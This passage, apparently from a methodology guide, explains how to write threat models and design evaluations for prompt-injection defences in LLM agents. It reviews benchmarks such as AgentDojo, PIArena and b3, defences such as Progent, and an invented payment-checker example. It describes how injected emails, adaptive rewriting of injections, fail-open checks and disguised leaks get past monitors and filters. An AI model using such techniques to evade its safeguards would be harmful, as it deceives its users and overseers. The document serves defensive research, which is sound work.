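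PFI's exclusions fit its title better, because the title promises only to prevent privilege escalation, in which an outsider gains the use of the user's permissions. Hallucination needs no attacker, and a supply-chain attacker has to get a bad tool or component into the system, which is harder than publishing a web page. The author of a hostile page could cause denial of service, though, by trapping the agent in a loop. That wouldn't get him the user's files, so excluding it is consistent with the title, but it does undermine the introduction, where Kim and colleagues say that users can "fully utilize their LLM agents with confidence".

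The weak point of the PFI list is the reason it gives, which relies on "orthogonal defenses". Kim and colleagues cite three works for these defences, but none is evidently about denial of service. One is mainly an attack that steals part of a commercial model, and another is a research agenda for supply chains. The third entry is probably a slip, because it combines the author names from a 2024 *Nature* article on detecting hallucinations with the title of an unrelated paper on agents, which also appears elsewhere in the reference list. The survey of prompt injection defences by Wang, Li and colleagues also found none that protects availability. A limit on steps or spending would be a simple partial remedy. Joos and Pradel, for example, ran their agent with a limit of 40 steps and a budget of $2. If Kim and colleagues had named such a limit, readers could have judged whether it was enough.

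An exclusion can be fair even if an attacker can switch to the excluded attack. Jin and colleagues include malicious outside services among the attackers they consider, but exclude what a service does after the agent has sent it a permitted request. A malicious service can therefore wait for such a request and misuse the data in it. The exclusion is reasonable because no software on the user's computer can prevent that misuse, but the paper should state the exclusion where it lists malicious services as attackers.

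The attacker in Zhang's threat model also has an easy alternative. He may control files in a code repository, and Agent libOS can let an agent run commands. If the user lets the agent run a project's tests, a hostile test file may do damage that a sandbox would have contained. In Joos and Pradel's experiments, attacks using malicious repositories succeeded in all 85 attempts against an undefended agent. Zhang states in the abstract that the system provides no such sandbox, so the paper doesn't mislead readers, but anyone whose agent runs other people's code still needs a separate sandbox.

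### Whether a long list makes the claim empty

A sceptic can object that authors can make any security claim true by excluding enough attacks. Suppose testers beat the payment check with a scheduled payment, and the team excludes scheduled payments. The testers then beat it with an invoice in an attachment, and the team excludes attachments. If this continues, the claim will cover only attacks that the team has already seen fail, so it will be true but add nothing to the test results.

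The usual reply is that other people can combine narrow claims into a broader one. Suppose one claim covers the attackers A₁ under the assumptions T₁ and promises P₁, and another covers A₂ under T₂ and promises P₂. If both hold for the same system S, then

∀a ∈ A₁ ∩ A₂: (T₁ ∧ T₂) ⇒ (P₁(S, a) ∧ P₂(S, a))

Villa and colleagues want to define security for AI as cryptographers do, as a game that an attacker with stated powers wins by making the system violate a stated condition. The condition can have several parts, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they report a proof that designers can treat such parts separately and then combine them. They leave the definition of "harmless" to whoever writes the condition.

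As the formula shows, a combined claim covers only attackers who belong to both classes, and it depends on every assumption in both lists. Both original claims must also hold for the combined system, which may not have been tested by either team. FIDES and the payment check would complement each other well. The check would stop a payment to the altered account number that the tested FIDES rule lets through, and FIDES could stop the assistant from sending a confidential file to a stranger, which the check doesn't cover. But the check has to run after FIDES has replaced its variables with their contents. Otherwise it would compare placeholders with the list of payees and refuse those payments. Even a correct combination would not cover false summaries, because both teams exclude them.

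The reply is right when the claimed protection is useful on its own and the authors state exactly what it needs from the rest of the system. The objection is right when the authors exclude cases because attacks succeeded there, when nobody can supply the missing protection, or when the abstract still makes the broad claim. The number of exclusions matters little. The payment check could exclude false summaries, stolen passwords, a hacked bank and a dozen other things and still protect the user's money from strangers who send fake invoices. But if it excluded payments to accounts named in an email, that single exclusion would remove almost all of the protection.

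## Matching the evaluation to the threat model

The payment check team has now stated what it promises, for which system and against which attacker. It still needs experiments that could prove the promise false. A popular benchmark may not test that promise, because its developers have already decided where the attacker can write and what counts as success, and their attacker may differ from the one in the paper.

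### From claims to tests

For each security goal and each field in the attacker description, an author should name an experiment, a measure and a result that would refute the claim. The table does this for the payment check, against an attacker who can practise on his own copy of the assistant and send the user up to 200 emails.

| What the paper states | Experiment | Measure | Result that refutes it |
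|---|---|---|---|
| No payment goes to an unlisted payee | Replace the model with a script that requests forbidden payments through every tool that moves money | Requests sent to the payment service | One request naming an unlisted payee |
| The assistant still pays genuine invoices | Run ordinary tasks with and without the check | Share of tasks completed | A bigger drop than the paper allows |
| The attacker wants money and writes only his own emails (goal, channel, control) | Plant fraudulent invoices in subject lines, message bodies and attachments | Forbidden payments, counted for each place | One forbidden payment |
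| He knows how the check works and adapts to it (knowledge, adaptation) | Give attackers the code and let them look for payee details that it misreads | Forbidden payments | One forbidden payment |
| He practises on a copy and sends up to 200 emails (feedback, tries, computing power) | Let attackers work up to these limits and record their computing time | Share of simulated users hit at least once | One user hit |
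| Outsiders cannot edit the list | Try to change the list through every tool | Changes to the list | One change, which shows that the assumption is false |
| The payment service pays the account named in the call | None | None | None, so the paper labels this an assumption |

In AgentDojo's office tasks, a defence could get a perfect score because the model ignored the injections. The script in the first row avoids this problem by testing the check regardless of what the model would have done. It would be the wrong test for a defence that trains the model to refuse, because it leaves out the trained model.

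A paper should label any claim it hasn't tested as an assumption. For example, a team might claim that its check on payment requests also stops fraudulent invoices sent as images, when it has tested only text invoices. The design supports the claim, because the check reads the payment request and never the invoice. The paper can make that argument, but it should also say that nobody has tested images.

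### The threat model inside AgentDojo

AgentDojo fixes most of the threat model's attacker fields in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues marked the places in the simulated data where an attacker can write, such as an email or a web page. For each user task, the software looks up which tools the task requires and puts injections only into their output, so an agent that uses the tools it needs will encounter the attack. The 629 security cases combine 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, with 240 cases for office work, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking.

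The standard attacker also knows the names of the user and the model, and puts both in his message. In one comparison, getting both names right raised the success rate only slightly, from 45.8% with neither name to 47.7%, while addressing the wrong model lowered it to 23.7%. The attacker can't choose where his text appears within a tool's output, although injections near the end worked best. How much of the output he controls varies between environments, which Debenedetti and colleagues suggest is one reason attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment.

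Code usually decides whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the state of the environment. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found an exception for one Slack goal, where the code looks for the attacker's tool call in the log, whether or not the call went through. The code therefore counts the attack as successful even when a defence blocks the call, so they corrected those results by hand. Anyone testing a defence that blocks calls should make the same correction.

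The benchmark's design limits what a good score can show:

- Debenedetti and colleagues concede that limits on the length or format of injections would represent realistic attackers better. A real attacker may have only a calendar title or a short payment reference to write in.
- In only 17% of cases do the tools needed for the user's task also suffice for the attack. A very simple defence, in which the model picks its tools before it reads any untrusted text, therefore cut attack success to 7.5%.
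- Each run contains one user task. An injection that tells the agent to wait for a later, more useful task never gets its chance.
- All content is text, so the results don't cover agents that read screenshots or scanned invoices.

The 17% figure is particularly relevant to the payment check because a user who asks the assistant to pay a bill has to let it use the payment tool, which is also the tool the thief wants. Reporting only the average over all cases could hide a failure in the cases that resemble the product, so those cases are worth reporting separately.

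Readers should also treat AgentDojo's headline figure with caution. AgentDojo states in its introduction that attacks succeed in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, but its results show rates of 33.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47.7% for GPT-4o, the two agents that completed the most tasks when not under attack.

### Benchmarks that change the assumptions

AgentDyn, a benchmark from 2026, changes the user's tasks. Narisetty and colleagues describe these tasks as dynamic and open-ended, and say that testing Progent and CaMeL on them exposed badly assigned policies and too much blocking. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested other defences on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using GPT-4o and AgentDojo's standard attack. Without a defence, the agent's utility score was about the same on the two benchmarks, 52% and 56%. With the defence PromptArmor, utility was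 38% on AgentDojo and 6% on AgentDyn. The attack success rate was also lower on AgentDyn, at 1% compared with 6% on AgentDojo, so a paper that left out utility could make PromptArmor appear to work better on AgentDyn.

PIArena is a platform for running many attacks and defences on the same data, and it changes both the attacker and his goal. Most of its tasks involve answering questions about a document or summarizing it. The attacker wants to insert text into the model's answer rather than trigger a tool call. That text may be a phishing link, an advertisement, or a false message that the user's subscription has expired or the system has crashed.

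Geng and colleagues also added an adaptive attack, in which a language model rewrites the injection using ten strategies, such as disguising it as a note from the document's author. If none of these versions works, the language model revises them, making the text less conspicuous if the defence detected it and more forceful if the target model ignored it. The table compares this attack with a fixed one that combines several known tricks. The figures are averages over 13 datasets with a small Qwen model.

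| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| AttentionTracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |

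PISanitizer looks excellent against the fixed attack but nearly useless against the adaptive one. AttentionTracker stops almost all attacks, but it also blocks most of the useful work. The adaptive attacker can tell whether the defence detected the injected text, as can some of Nasr and colleagues' attackers. PIArena also uses a language model to judge success, which AgentDojo's developers avoided. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found 98 correct.

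None of this tests the payment check, which controls payments, not answers. One PIArena experiment measures the harm that the check's developers excluded as a non-goal. The attacker planted false information in documents that the model used to answer questions, so the planted text needed no instructions. The attack worked in 81% of cases without a defence and in 58% to 82% with the four defences that try to let the model answer safely. A team that excludes false summaries could cite these figures to show its users how serious the exclusion is.

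The b3 benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) leaves out most of the agent and tests single calls to the model. Each test, called a "threat snapshot", captures one call at the moment of attack. It contains everything the model would receive at that point, a rule for inserting the attack, and a rule for scoring the response between 0 and 1. Because the model receives its full input afresh at every call, a researcher can test the attacked call without simulating the steps before it.

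This makes it easier to cover more kinds of attack. The ten simulated applications include attacks by the user, poisoned tool descriptions and denial of service. Each application has three versions, one with a basic system prompt, one with a stricter prompt and one with the same model acting as a judge, which gives 30 snapshots. In an online game, 947 people produced 194,331 different attacks against seven models, and Bazinska and colleagues kept 210 of them. Each model then responds five times to each of 21 attacks per snapshot, for a total of 3,150 responses.

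A b3 score measures a model, so it can't support a claim about a complete agent. It could help estimate how often a model requests a fraudulent payment, but not whether the payment check would block the request. Bazinska and colleagues also say they didn't measure how well the models do their normal work, or how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document.

Bazinska and colleagues kept the attacks that scored best on average against the seven models in the game, so a later model is tested on attacks that nobody tuned to it. Newer and more capable models generally did better, and the researchers think this is probably because those models follow instructions better. The choice of attacks could also have contributed, although the ranking held up when the researchers varied that choice.

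### Progent and its reproduction

Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that an attacker can control anything the tools return, but not the model or its system prompt. They exclude attacks that need no more permission than the user's task does, and attacks that only affect text. Two attacker goals in AgentDojo's travel environment use an injection to steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues removed both, arguing that someone who controls the hotel information could simply falsify it. This is consistent with their exclusions, but it drops 40 of the original 629 cases, so a comparison with another defence should drop the same 40.

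Progent's formal guarantee concerns changes to its policy. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent works. If P is the current policy, P′ the proposed one, and A(P) the set of tool calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval unless the new policy allows nothing the old one forbade, which a logic solver checks. A single update that added a permission without approval would refute the guarantee.

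Shi and colleagues approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user, when they measured the drop in attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The guarantee can't stop a bad update in that setting, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well the language model writes policies and how well the software enforces them. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged throughout, and 0% when a person reviewed the policies. That person was playing a user with strong security awareness, so the 0% doesn't predict how a busy office worker would do. Only 6% of updates asked for more permissions, which keeps the number of decisions low.

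The same careless user appears in Progent's three adaptive tests, which target the model that updates the policy. The first attack gives that model a conditional instruction to allow every tool, the second asks it to permit whatever the attack needs, and the third uses AgentVigil, a program that searches for effective injections. Shi and colleagues say the attacks raised the success rate only marginally, but their chart doesn't give exact numbers. Narisetty and colleagues put the results at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. That reading is second-hand, so an author should check it against Progent's released results before citing it.

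In the June 2026 reproduction by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs, and the rate was 2.6% under their hand-written adaptive attack. The paper is a preprint without peer review from LaunchSafe, a small company that builds security tools on the same approach as Progent. The researchers used a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single adaptive template. They tested only the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, leaving out the fourth. Of the 160 cases in each run, the 48 office cases could not show a reduction because no attack succeeded there even without Progent.

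The two papers agree that Progent stops most of these attacks, but they disagree about its drawbacks. Shi and colleagues report that utility held up. In the reproduction, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small Qwen model also wrote the policies, which may have been so strict that they blocked legitimate work. If so, that strictness may also partly explain the low attack success rate.

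An attack that uses only permitted calls would test Progent's limits more directly. For example, an injection could change the text of a message that the user has asked the agent to send. Narisetty and colleagues plan to study this kind of attack next. A successful attack would matter to users, but whether it refutes Progent's claim depends on whether the threat model excludes such attacks. An author who wants to cover them has to drop the exclusion before running the test.

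### What zero leaks in 15,000 attacks covers

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report an even better result than Progent's in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. They compared nine configurations of a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, including an authentication token. They concluded that only output filtering worked, with zero leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks a reply if it contains text from the system prompt.

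The attacker was a chatbot user who could send messages and read the replies but couldn't see inside the system. A language model played this role, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and rewriting the most successful ones. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. Attacks on five defences that relied at least partly on a model's judgement reached a severity score of 0.9 out of 1 after 39 to 277 rounds. Each of the two configurations with the output filter went through three runs of 5,000 attacks, and the score stayed at zero. That makes 30,000 attacks in total, so the stated 15,000 may be the number for each configuration.

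The score of zero means only that the scoring code found no exact copies of the secrets (ignoring case), no mention of the chatbot's name, and no passages of at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter also looked for exact text from the system prompt. If it blocks everything the scoring code counts, the score has to be zero, however clever the attacker is. A reply that spelled out the token with spaces between its characters could get past the filter and still count as no leak.

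More attacks of the same kind wouldn't have revealed that the score missed disguised leaks, because the attacker used that score to decide which messages to improve. He had no reason to pursue leaks it didn't count. A better test would ask the attacker to submit the secret at the end and compare his answer with the real one. It would then not matter how he got the secret out of the chatbot.

The conclusion that only output filtering worked depends on what counts as a leak. Deep and colleagues also tested all the other defences together, without the filter. This configuration leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, and the highest score was 0.10. Each secret adds 0.30 to the score, so the leaks can only have been the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. If the goal is to protect the secrets, this configuration worked too, though it was tested in only one series of attacks.

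The result also doesn't transfer to an email assistant without further work. The study had no third party planting text and no tools, and a filter on the chatbot's replies wouldn't catch a secret that an agent put into an outgoing email or a web address. The zero does support the claim that a user of this chatbot can't get it to display its system prompt word for word. That protection is useful against careless leaks, and a developer can add such a filter with little effort.

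### How much a success rate can show

Even a well-matched test uses a limited number of cases, and a paper should report the resulting uncertainty. Suppose attacks succeed in 4 of 200 cases, so the measured rate is p = 0.02 with n = 200. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small rates, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. If the 200 cases are independent draws from some larger collection, the rate for the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

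A test with no successes doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no success in 200 independent cases would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero successes in 200 cases therefore give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.5%. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 1.9%, so a paper should state which bound it uses.

The size of a test limits what it can settle. Suppose a paper claims that at most 2% of attacks succeed, based on a test of 200 attacks. By the two-sided Wilson interval, only zero successes would support the claim, and eight or more would refute it. One to seven successes would be inconclusive, including four, which is exactly 2%.

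An interval also depends on what the researchers varied. Narisetty and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points for the 2.6%, but they ran the same cases three times, so it measures only how much the results changed between runs. Even that spread is small by luck, because the banking and Slack rates each varied by more than a percentage point and the changes cancelled out. The percentages imply about four successes in 160 cases per run, for which the Wilson interval is 1.0% to 6.3%. Over all three runs, the standard attack succeeded 17 times and the adaptive one 13 times, too small a difference to say that the adaptive attack was weaker.

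The intervals for b3 have a similar limit. Bazinska and colleagues repeatedly resample the model's responses but keep the attacks and snapshots fixed, so the intervals show how much a score would change if the same attacks were run again, but not if the 210 attacks were replaced with different ones.

AgentDojo's intervals are also probably too narrow to describe the uncertainty about new attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues give GPT-4o's 47.7% a margin of 3.9 percentage points, which is right only if the 629 cases are independent. But the cases reuse the same 27 attacker goals, and a goal that fails with one user task may well fail with most of the others. An author can estimate the uncertainty about new goals by resampling whole goals and whole user tasks instead of single cases.

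A confidence interval computed from sampled attacks doesn't cover an adaptive attacker whom the researchers didn't test. The interval is valid only if future attacks come from the same source as the sample, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that the sample missed. Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, yet an attacker who thinks of disguising the secret might succeed nearly every time. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks raised the success rate against one defence from 1% to over 95%, and no sensible interval around 1% would have included the higher rate.

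For adaptive attackers, the number of separate attackers is more informative than the number of attempts. Suppose five independent teams each spend a month on the payment check, send thousands of emails and all fail. If they are a fair sample of such teams, the calculation that gave an upper bound of 1.5% for 200 cases gives 45% for five teams, so nearly half of comparable teams might still succeed.

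## A worked example: from a vague threat model to a complete one

Suppose another team writes a paper about a checker for an assistant with email, calendar and payment tools. The paper and its results are invented. The checker examines each tool call before it runs. It allows payments only to accounts that the user has saved, and for other calls it asks a second language model whether the call fits the user's request. The team ran 200 test cases, each with an honest request and one email containing an attack from a fixed list. The attacker succeeded in 4 of them, or 2%. The abstract claims that the checker "prevents prompt injection", and the threat model is two sentences long:

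> Attackers inject malicious prompts into the assistant. Our checker blocks them.

### What a reader can't tell

The second sentence is already untrue, because four attacks got through. Someone deciding whether to use the checker would also have to guess the answers to these questions:

- Is the attacker a stranger who sends email, or could he be the user?
- Can he write calendar invitations, attachments or the reference line of a payment?
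- How many messages may he send, what does he know about the checker, and what does he see afterwards?
- Does "blocks them" mean that the model ignores the malicious text, or that the harmful call never runs?
- Does an unwanted calendar entry count as a success for the attacker? Does a false summary, or a password shown in the reply?
- What if the user tells the assistant to do whatever an email says?
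- Which model and which version of the assistant did the team test, and with what permissions?
- What happens to a tool call if the checker crashes?
- How much ordinary work does the checker prevent?

A taxonomy of injections, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), argues that defences and benchmarks treat prompt injection as a uniform threat, so developers can't match a defence to their threat model. An attack's properties depend on what the user asked for and on the system around the model. For example, a planted request to forward a file is harmless if the assistant can't send anything, but hard to spot if the user has just asked the assistant to forward some files.

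### Filling in the fields

The threat model starts by describing the system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary alongside security claims. The team in this example can copy most of this from its configuration files.

The trust labels take more thought. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a close real counterpart, a defence that learns from past runs which tool calls are normal. In its example of an email assistant, tools that read contacts or drafts return trusted data, while tools that read emails or attachments return untrusted data. The calendar doesn't fit either group because it mixes the user's own entries with invitations from strangers, so the invented team labels all of it untrusted. Drafts would need the same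 caution, since a draft reply often quotes the message it answers.

The checker's code has to be on the trusted list, but that doesn't make it correct. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested rule-based monitors on 33 attack variants, some of which disguised an address or hid it in a list of recipients. A monitor with naive checks would have let through 18 of them, and one with more careful checks would have let through 6. The team should therefore publish the checker's code.

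*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two extreme attackers, and the team could choose either. The "realistic" attacker knows nothing about the agent, the defence or the user's task, and can't watch the agent. The adaptive attacker knows all of this and sees everything that goes in and out of the agent. The invented team picks an attacker in between, who knows the checker and can practise on his own copy but can't see into the user's account. The team limits him to 20 messages because it guesses that if a stranger sent more, they would end up in the spam folder.

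The goals need to specify a forbidden event that a tester can check for. Aljumaily and colleagues require that no call with side effects differ from what the user's request authorises, and they check this with code that doesn't rely on the defence. The invented team likewise lists the forbidden calls for each case in advance and uses a script to compare them with the calls that ran. The team can promise that no payment goes to an unsaved account because ordinary code enforces that rule. It relies on a language model to control emails, invitations and deletions, so for these it promises only to reduce the number of unwanted calls.

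It also needs a goal for useful work, which papers often neglect. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 66 of 86 papers on threats to agents gave an attack success rate or a similar score as their main result. Only 19 of those also reported how much useful work the agent did under the same attack.

The assumptions have to cover what happens when the checker fails. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold in conversation, includes a defence called Policy-Guard, in which a language model approves or blocks each call. If the check produces an error, the call goes ahead, so an attacker who could provoke errors could bypass the defence. The invented checker refuses the call instead, which also blocks some ordinary work.

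The hardest non-goal to word concerns users who hand over a decision. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets an action depend entirely on text that an attacker can change, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". They don't exclude partial delegation. If the user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol is still an attack. For a payment assistant, excluding all full delegation would leave out the most important fraud, because people will ask it to pay whatever bills have arrived. The team therefore excludes full delegation for email and the calendar but not for payments.

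Like Sequeira and colleagues, the team excludes attacks that change only the assistant's reply, since these attacks produce no tool call to block. This exclusion is fair only if the app displays replies as plain text, so that an image link in a reply can't leak data.

Here is the full specification, in about 250 words:

| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | A private user's assistant, version 1.2, on one fixed model version. It reads and sends email, reads and edits the calendar, and makes or schedules payments. The app shows replies as plain text. |
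| Assets | The user's money, messages, files and calendar. |
| Trusted | The user's typed request, the system prompt, the saved accounts, the code of the app, checker and tools, and the payment service. |
| Untrusted | Emails, attachments, the whole calendar, payment references and the assistant's model. |
| Attacker | A stranger who wants money or data, or wants to disrupt the calendar. He sends up to 20 emails or invitations and controls all their content. He knows how the checker works, practises on his own copy for a day on one graphics processor, adapts his texts, and sees only what the assistant sends him. |
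| Goals | 1. No payment goes to an unsaved account. 2. Emails, invitations and deletions that the user did not request run less often than without the checker. 3. The assistant completes at least 90% as many ordinary tasks as without the checker. |
| Assumptions | Outsiders cannot edit the saved accounts. No call bypasses the checker. If the checker fails, the call does not run. |
| Non-goals | Hostile users and pasted text; leaks and false statements in replies, which the checker never sees; requests to do whatever a message says, except payments; denial of service; attacks on the trusted parts. |

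### What the 2% means now

With the specification in place, a reader can tell that the four successes in the invented test were forbidden calls that ran. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) points out that a single success rate can merge different outcomes. The model may refuse, it may attempt the call and be stopped by a gate, or the call may run and leak data. Aljumaily and colleagues tested two small open-weight models behind their strictest monitor. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of cases, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. If the 2% in the invented test had counted proposed calls, it would have measured the model's behavior but not the checker's.

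Even so, the 2% doesn't show that the checker helped, because the team never ran the same cases without it. Evaluating the second goal requires that run. If 70 of the 200 attacks succeed with the checker off, it stops 66 of those 70, or 94%. If only the same four attacks succeed with the checker off, it stops none. Sequeira and colleagues report their main result as the share of successful injections blocked, which was 94.3%.

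It also matters which four attacks succeeded. Suppose there were 50 cases for each of four targets: payments, emails, invitations and deletions. Suppose also that all four successes were emails that sent a file to a stranger. The success rate is then 8% for emails and zero for the rest. The zero for payments is consistent with the promise about them, but 50 failed attacks are weak evidence, and the main reason to believe the promise is the code that compares accounts.

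The number of tries changes the figure more. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

An attacker who wants files would do better to use only the kind of attack that works 8% of the time. Over 20 independent attempts, his chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. But if the four successful cases succeed every time and the others never do, repeating the attacks doesn't help, and the figure stays at 2%.

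Real results tend to fall between these extremes. CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, tried attacks with five different goals on an agent running on a 2024 model (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The team has to send the 20 emails to find out where its own checker falls between the extremes.

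Some published rates cover repeated attempts, such as Claude Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark. The invented 2% is for one attempt, so it is a much weaker result, even before accounting for how hard the attacks were.

The invented attacks were also easier to stop than those the specification allows, because the 200 cases came from a fixed list, while the attacker in the specification adapts his texts to the checker. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, static attacks on simple tool-calling agents have been saturated since mid-2025, so a low success rate for such attacks is no longer strong evidence of security. He et al. measured an attack success rate of 0% for their own defence against static attacks and 6.6% against adaptive ones on Gemini 2.5. Under adaptive attacks, the rates for other defences that had done well in the static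 test were between 29.5% and 82.0%. Readers can't tell from the 2% which of these defences the invented checker resembles.

Every request in the 200 cases was honest, so the experiment provides no evidence about hostile users or text pasted into the prompt. If the team labelled the user's prompt untrusted, the paper would claim protection against both without having tested either. The team also couldn't assume that the 2% applies to attacks through the user's prompt. When Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer, attacks that added text to the user's task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for their other attacks, though mostly by getting AgentBouncer to allow actions that weren't clearly harmful.

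The same applies if leaks through the text reply count as successes, because the scoring script reads only tool calls. The assistant could have printed the user's password in all 200 replies, and the result would still have been 4 in 200.

### Rewriting the headline claim

The author checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, says that claims should match the results in how far they can be expected to generalize. Here is the abstract's main claim before and after the team applies that rule:

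| Old version | New version |
|---|---|
| Our checker prevents prompt injection in AI assistants, blocking 98% of attacks. | We present a checker for the tool calls of an email, calendar and payment assistant. In 200 cases with an honest user and one fixed attack by email, a forbidden call ran in 4 (2%; 95% interval 0.8% to 5.0%). All four sent a file to a stranger. We did not test adaptive attackers, repeated attempts, the assistant without the checker, or ordinary tasks. We make no claim about hostile users or the text of replies. |

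The team had to remove the word "prevents" because four forbidden calls ran. "Attacks" became "one fixed attack by email", which excludes invitations, although the specification lets the attacker send them. The team could argue that the checker treats both channels alike, but that would be an argument from the design rather than a result.

The new version is less impressive, and its list of what hasn't been tested may worry the authors more than the reviewers. They can also use it to plan what to do before they submit. They can run the 200 cases and a set of ordinary tasks with and without the checker to test the second and third goals, and then give a few skilled attackers 20 messages each. If they can't do this, they should drop the untested goals or call them aims for later work.

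Aljumaily and colleagues have written an abstract this frank. They end it by saying that their evidence from real models covers only two open-weight models and static attacks, that their results on human approval come from simulation, and that one real result contradicts an assumption in the simulation. The warning is useful because the paper's most quotable figures are simulated, and a reader who missed it could easily cite them as measurements. For example, a protective prompt let through 29% of single attacks but failed within 25 attempts 100% of the time, partly because the simulation assumes that such defences weaken as the attacker keeps trying.

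### A template to reuse

An author can fill in the brackets and delete whatever doesn't apply. The last row belongs in the abstract as well.

| Field | Text to complete |
|---|---|
| System | We protect [agent and version] running on [model and version], with [tools and permissions]. |
| Assets | An attack could harm [assets], which belong to [people]. |
| Trust | We trust [inputs, components and people]. We treat every other input as untrusted, including [channels]. |
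| Attacker | [Who] wants [outcome]. He writes to [channel], controls [part of it], knows [details], sees [feedback], has [number] tries and [amount] of computing time, and [adapts or does not adapt]. |
| Goals | [Event] never happens, or happens less often than [baseline]. The agent still completes [share] of ordinary tasks. |
| Assumptions | Our claim applies only while [conditions] hold. |
| Non-goals | We claim nothing about [attacks or harms], because [reason]. |
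| Evidence | In [number] cases of [kind], [event] happened in [number]. We did not test [items]. |

In an attack paper, the system is usually someone else's product, so the authors should give its exact version and settings and say whether the attack respects the assumptions stated by the product's developers. The attacker field should list only the access the attack used. The goals field should state what the attacker achieved and what he could not have achieved without the agent. The non-goals might name other products that nobody has tried the attack on.

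A benchmark paper leaves most of the system field open, because whoever uses the benchmark supplies the model and the defence. It still has to specify the attacker's channels and what counts as success, and list the scoring code as trusted. *AgentSecBench* (2026) does this in one paragraph. The attacker can write retrieved content and tool outputs, but can't edit the system prompt, the evaluator, the defence's code or the code that computes the scores. The user is honest. The attacker succeeds if the model reveals a protected marker, produces a specified override token or selects a forbidden action. The word "selects" matters for the invented team because its checker steps in only after the model has selected a call, so calls that it blocks could still count as successes for the attacker.

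## How reviewers check threat models and non-goals

The team behind the invented checker has rewritten its abstract and can now submit the paper to a conference, where a program committee of other researchers decides whether to accept it. The committee's checks depend on the conference's written rules, its procedures and the habits of individual reviewers.

### The written rules

USENIX told authors working on machine learning security that their papers for the 2026 USENIX Security conference should include a threat model. The threat model should describe the attackers, the threat surfaces (the parts of the system open to attack), and the generality and practicality of the attack. USENIX has kept the same four items for 2027.

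These items cover only part of a full specification, namely A (the class of attackers) and some of S (the system). USENIX doesn't ask for trust assumptions, a security goal or non-goals. The last item refers to "the attack", so anyone writing a defence paper has to work out how it applies to them. The payment check team could satisfy all four items without stating that false summaries are out of scope.

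The rule is also less strict than some others. In 2026, USENIX listed requirements that authors had to meet to avoid rejection without review, such as an ethics appendix, anonymity and an unaltered template, but a threat model wasn't among them. USENIX also warns machine-learning authors about rejection without review, but for papers outside the conference's scope. A paper without a threat model will therefore probably reach the reviewers, who can cite the rule against it.

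The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), another leading security conference, appears to have no comparable rule. Its 2027 call for papers gives detailed instructions on ethics, vulnerability disclosure and the use of generative AI. The closest requirement to a rule on threat models is that theoretical papers make a convincing case for their practical relevance. Reviewers can still reject a paper because of its threat model, but they have to argue from general standards.

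Reviewers can cite the NeurIPS checklist item on matching claims to results when an abstract's claims cover attackers that nobody tested. Other venues, such as ACM CCS, NDSS and SaTML, have their own instructions. Conferences often revise these, so authors should read the current version before deciding what to include.

### How procedure affects the check

Both USENIX Security and IEEE S&P allow 13 pages of main text, and neither requires reviewers to read optional appendices. If authors move their non-goals to an appendix to save space, a reviewer who stops at page 13 will judge the paper as if it had none. The full specification of the invented checker is about 250 words long and would fit on less than half a page, so it belongs in the main text.

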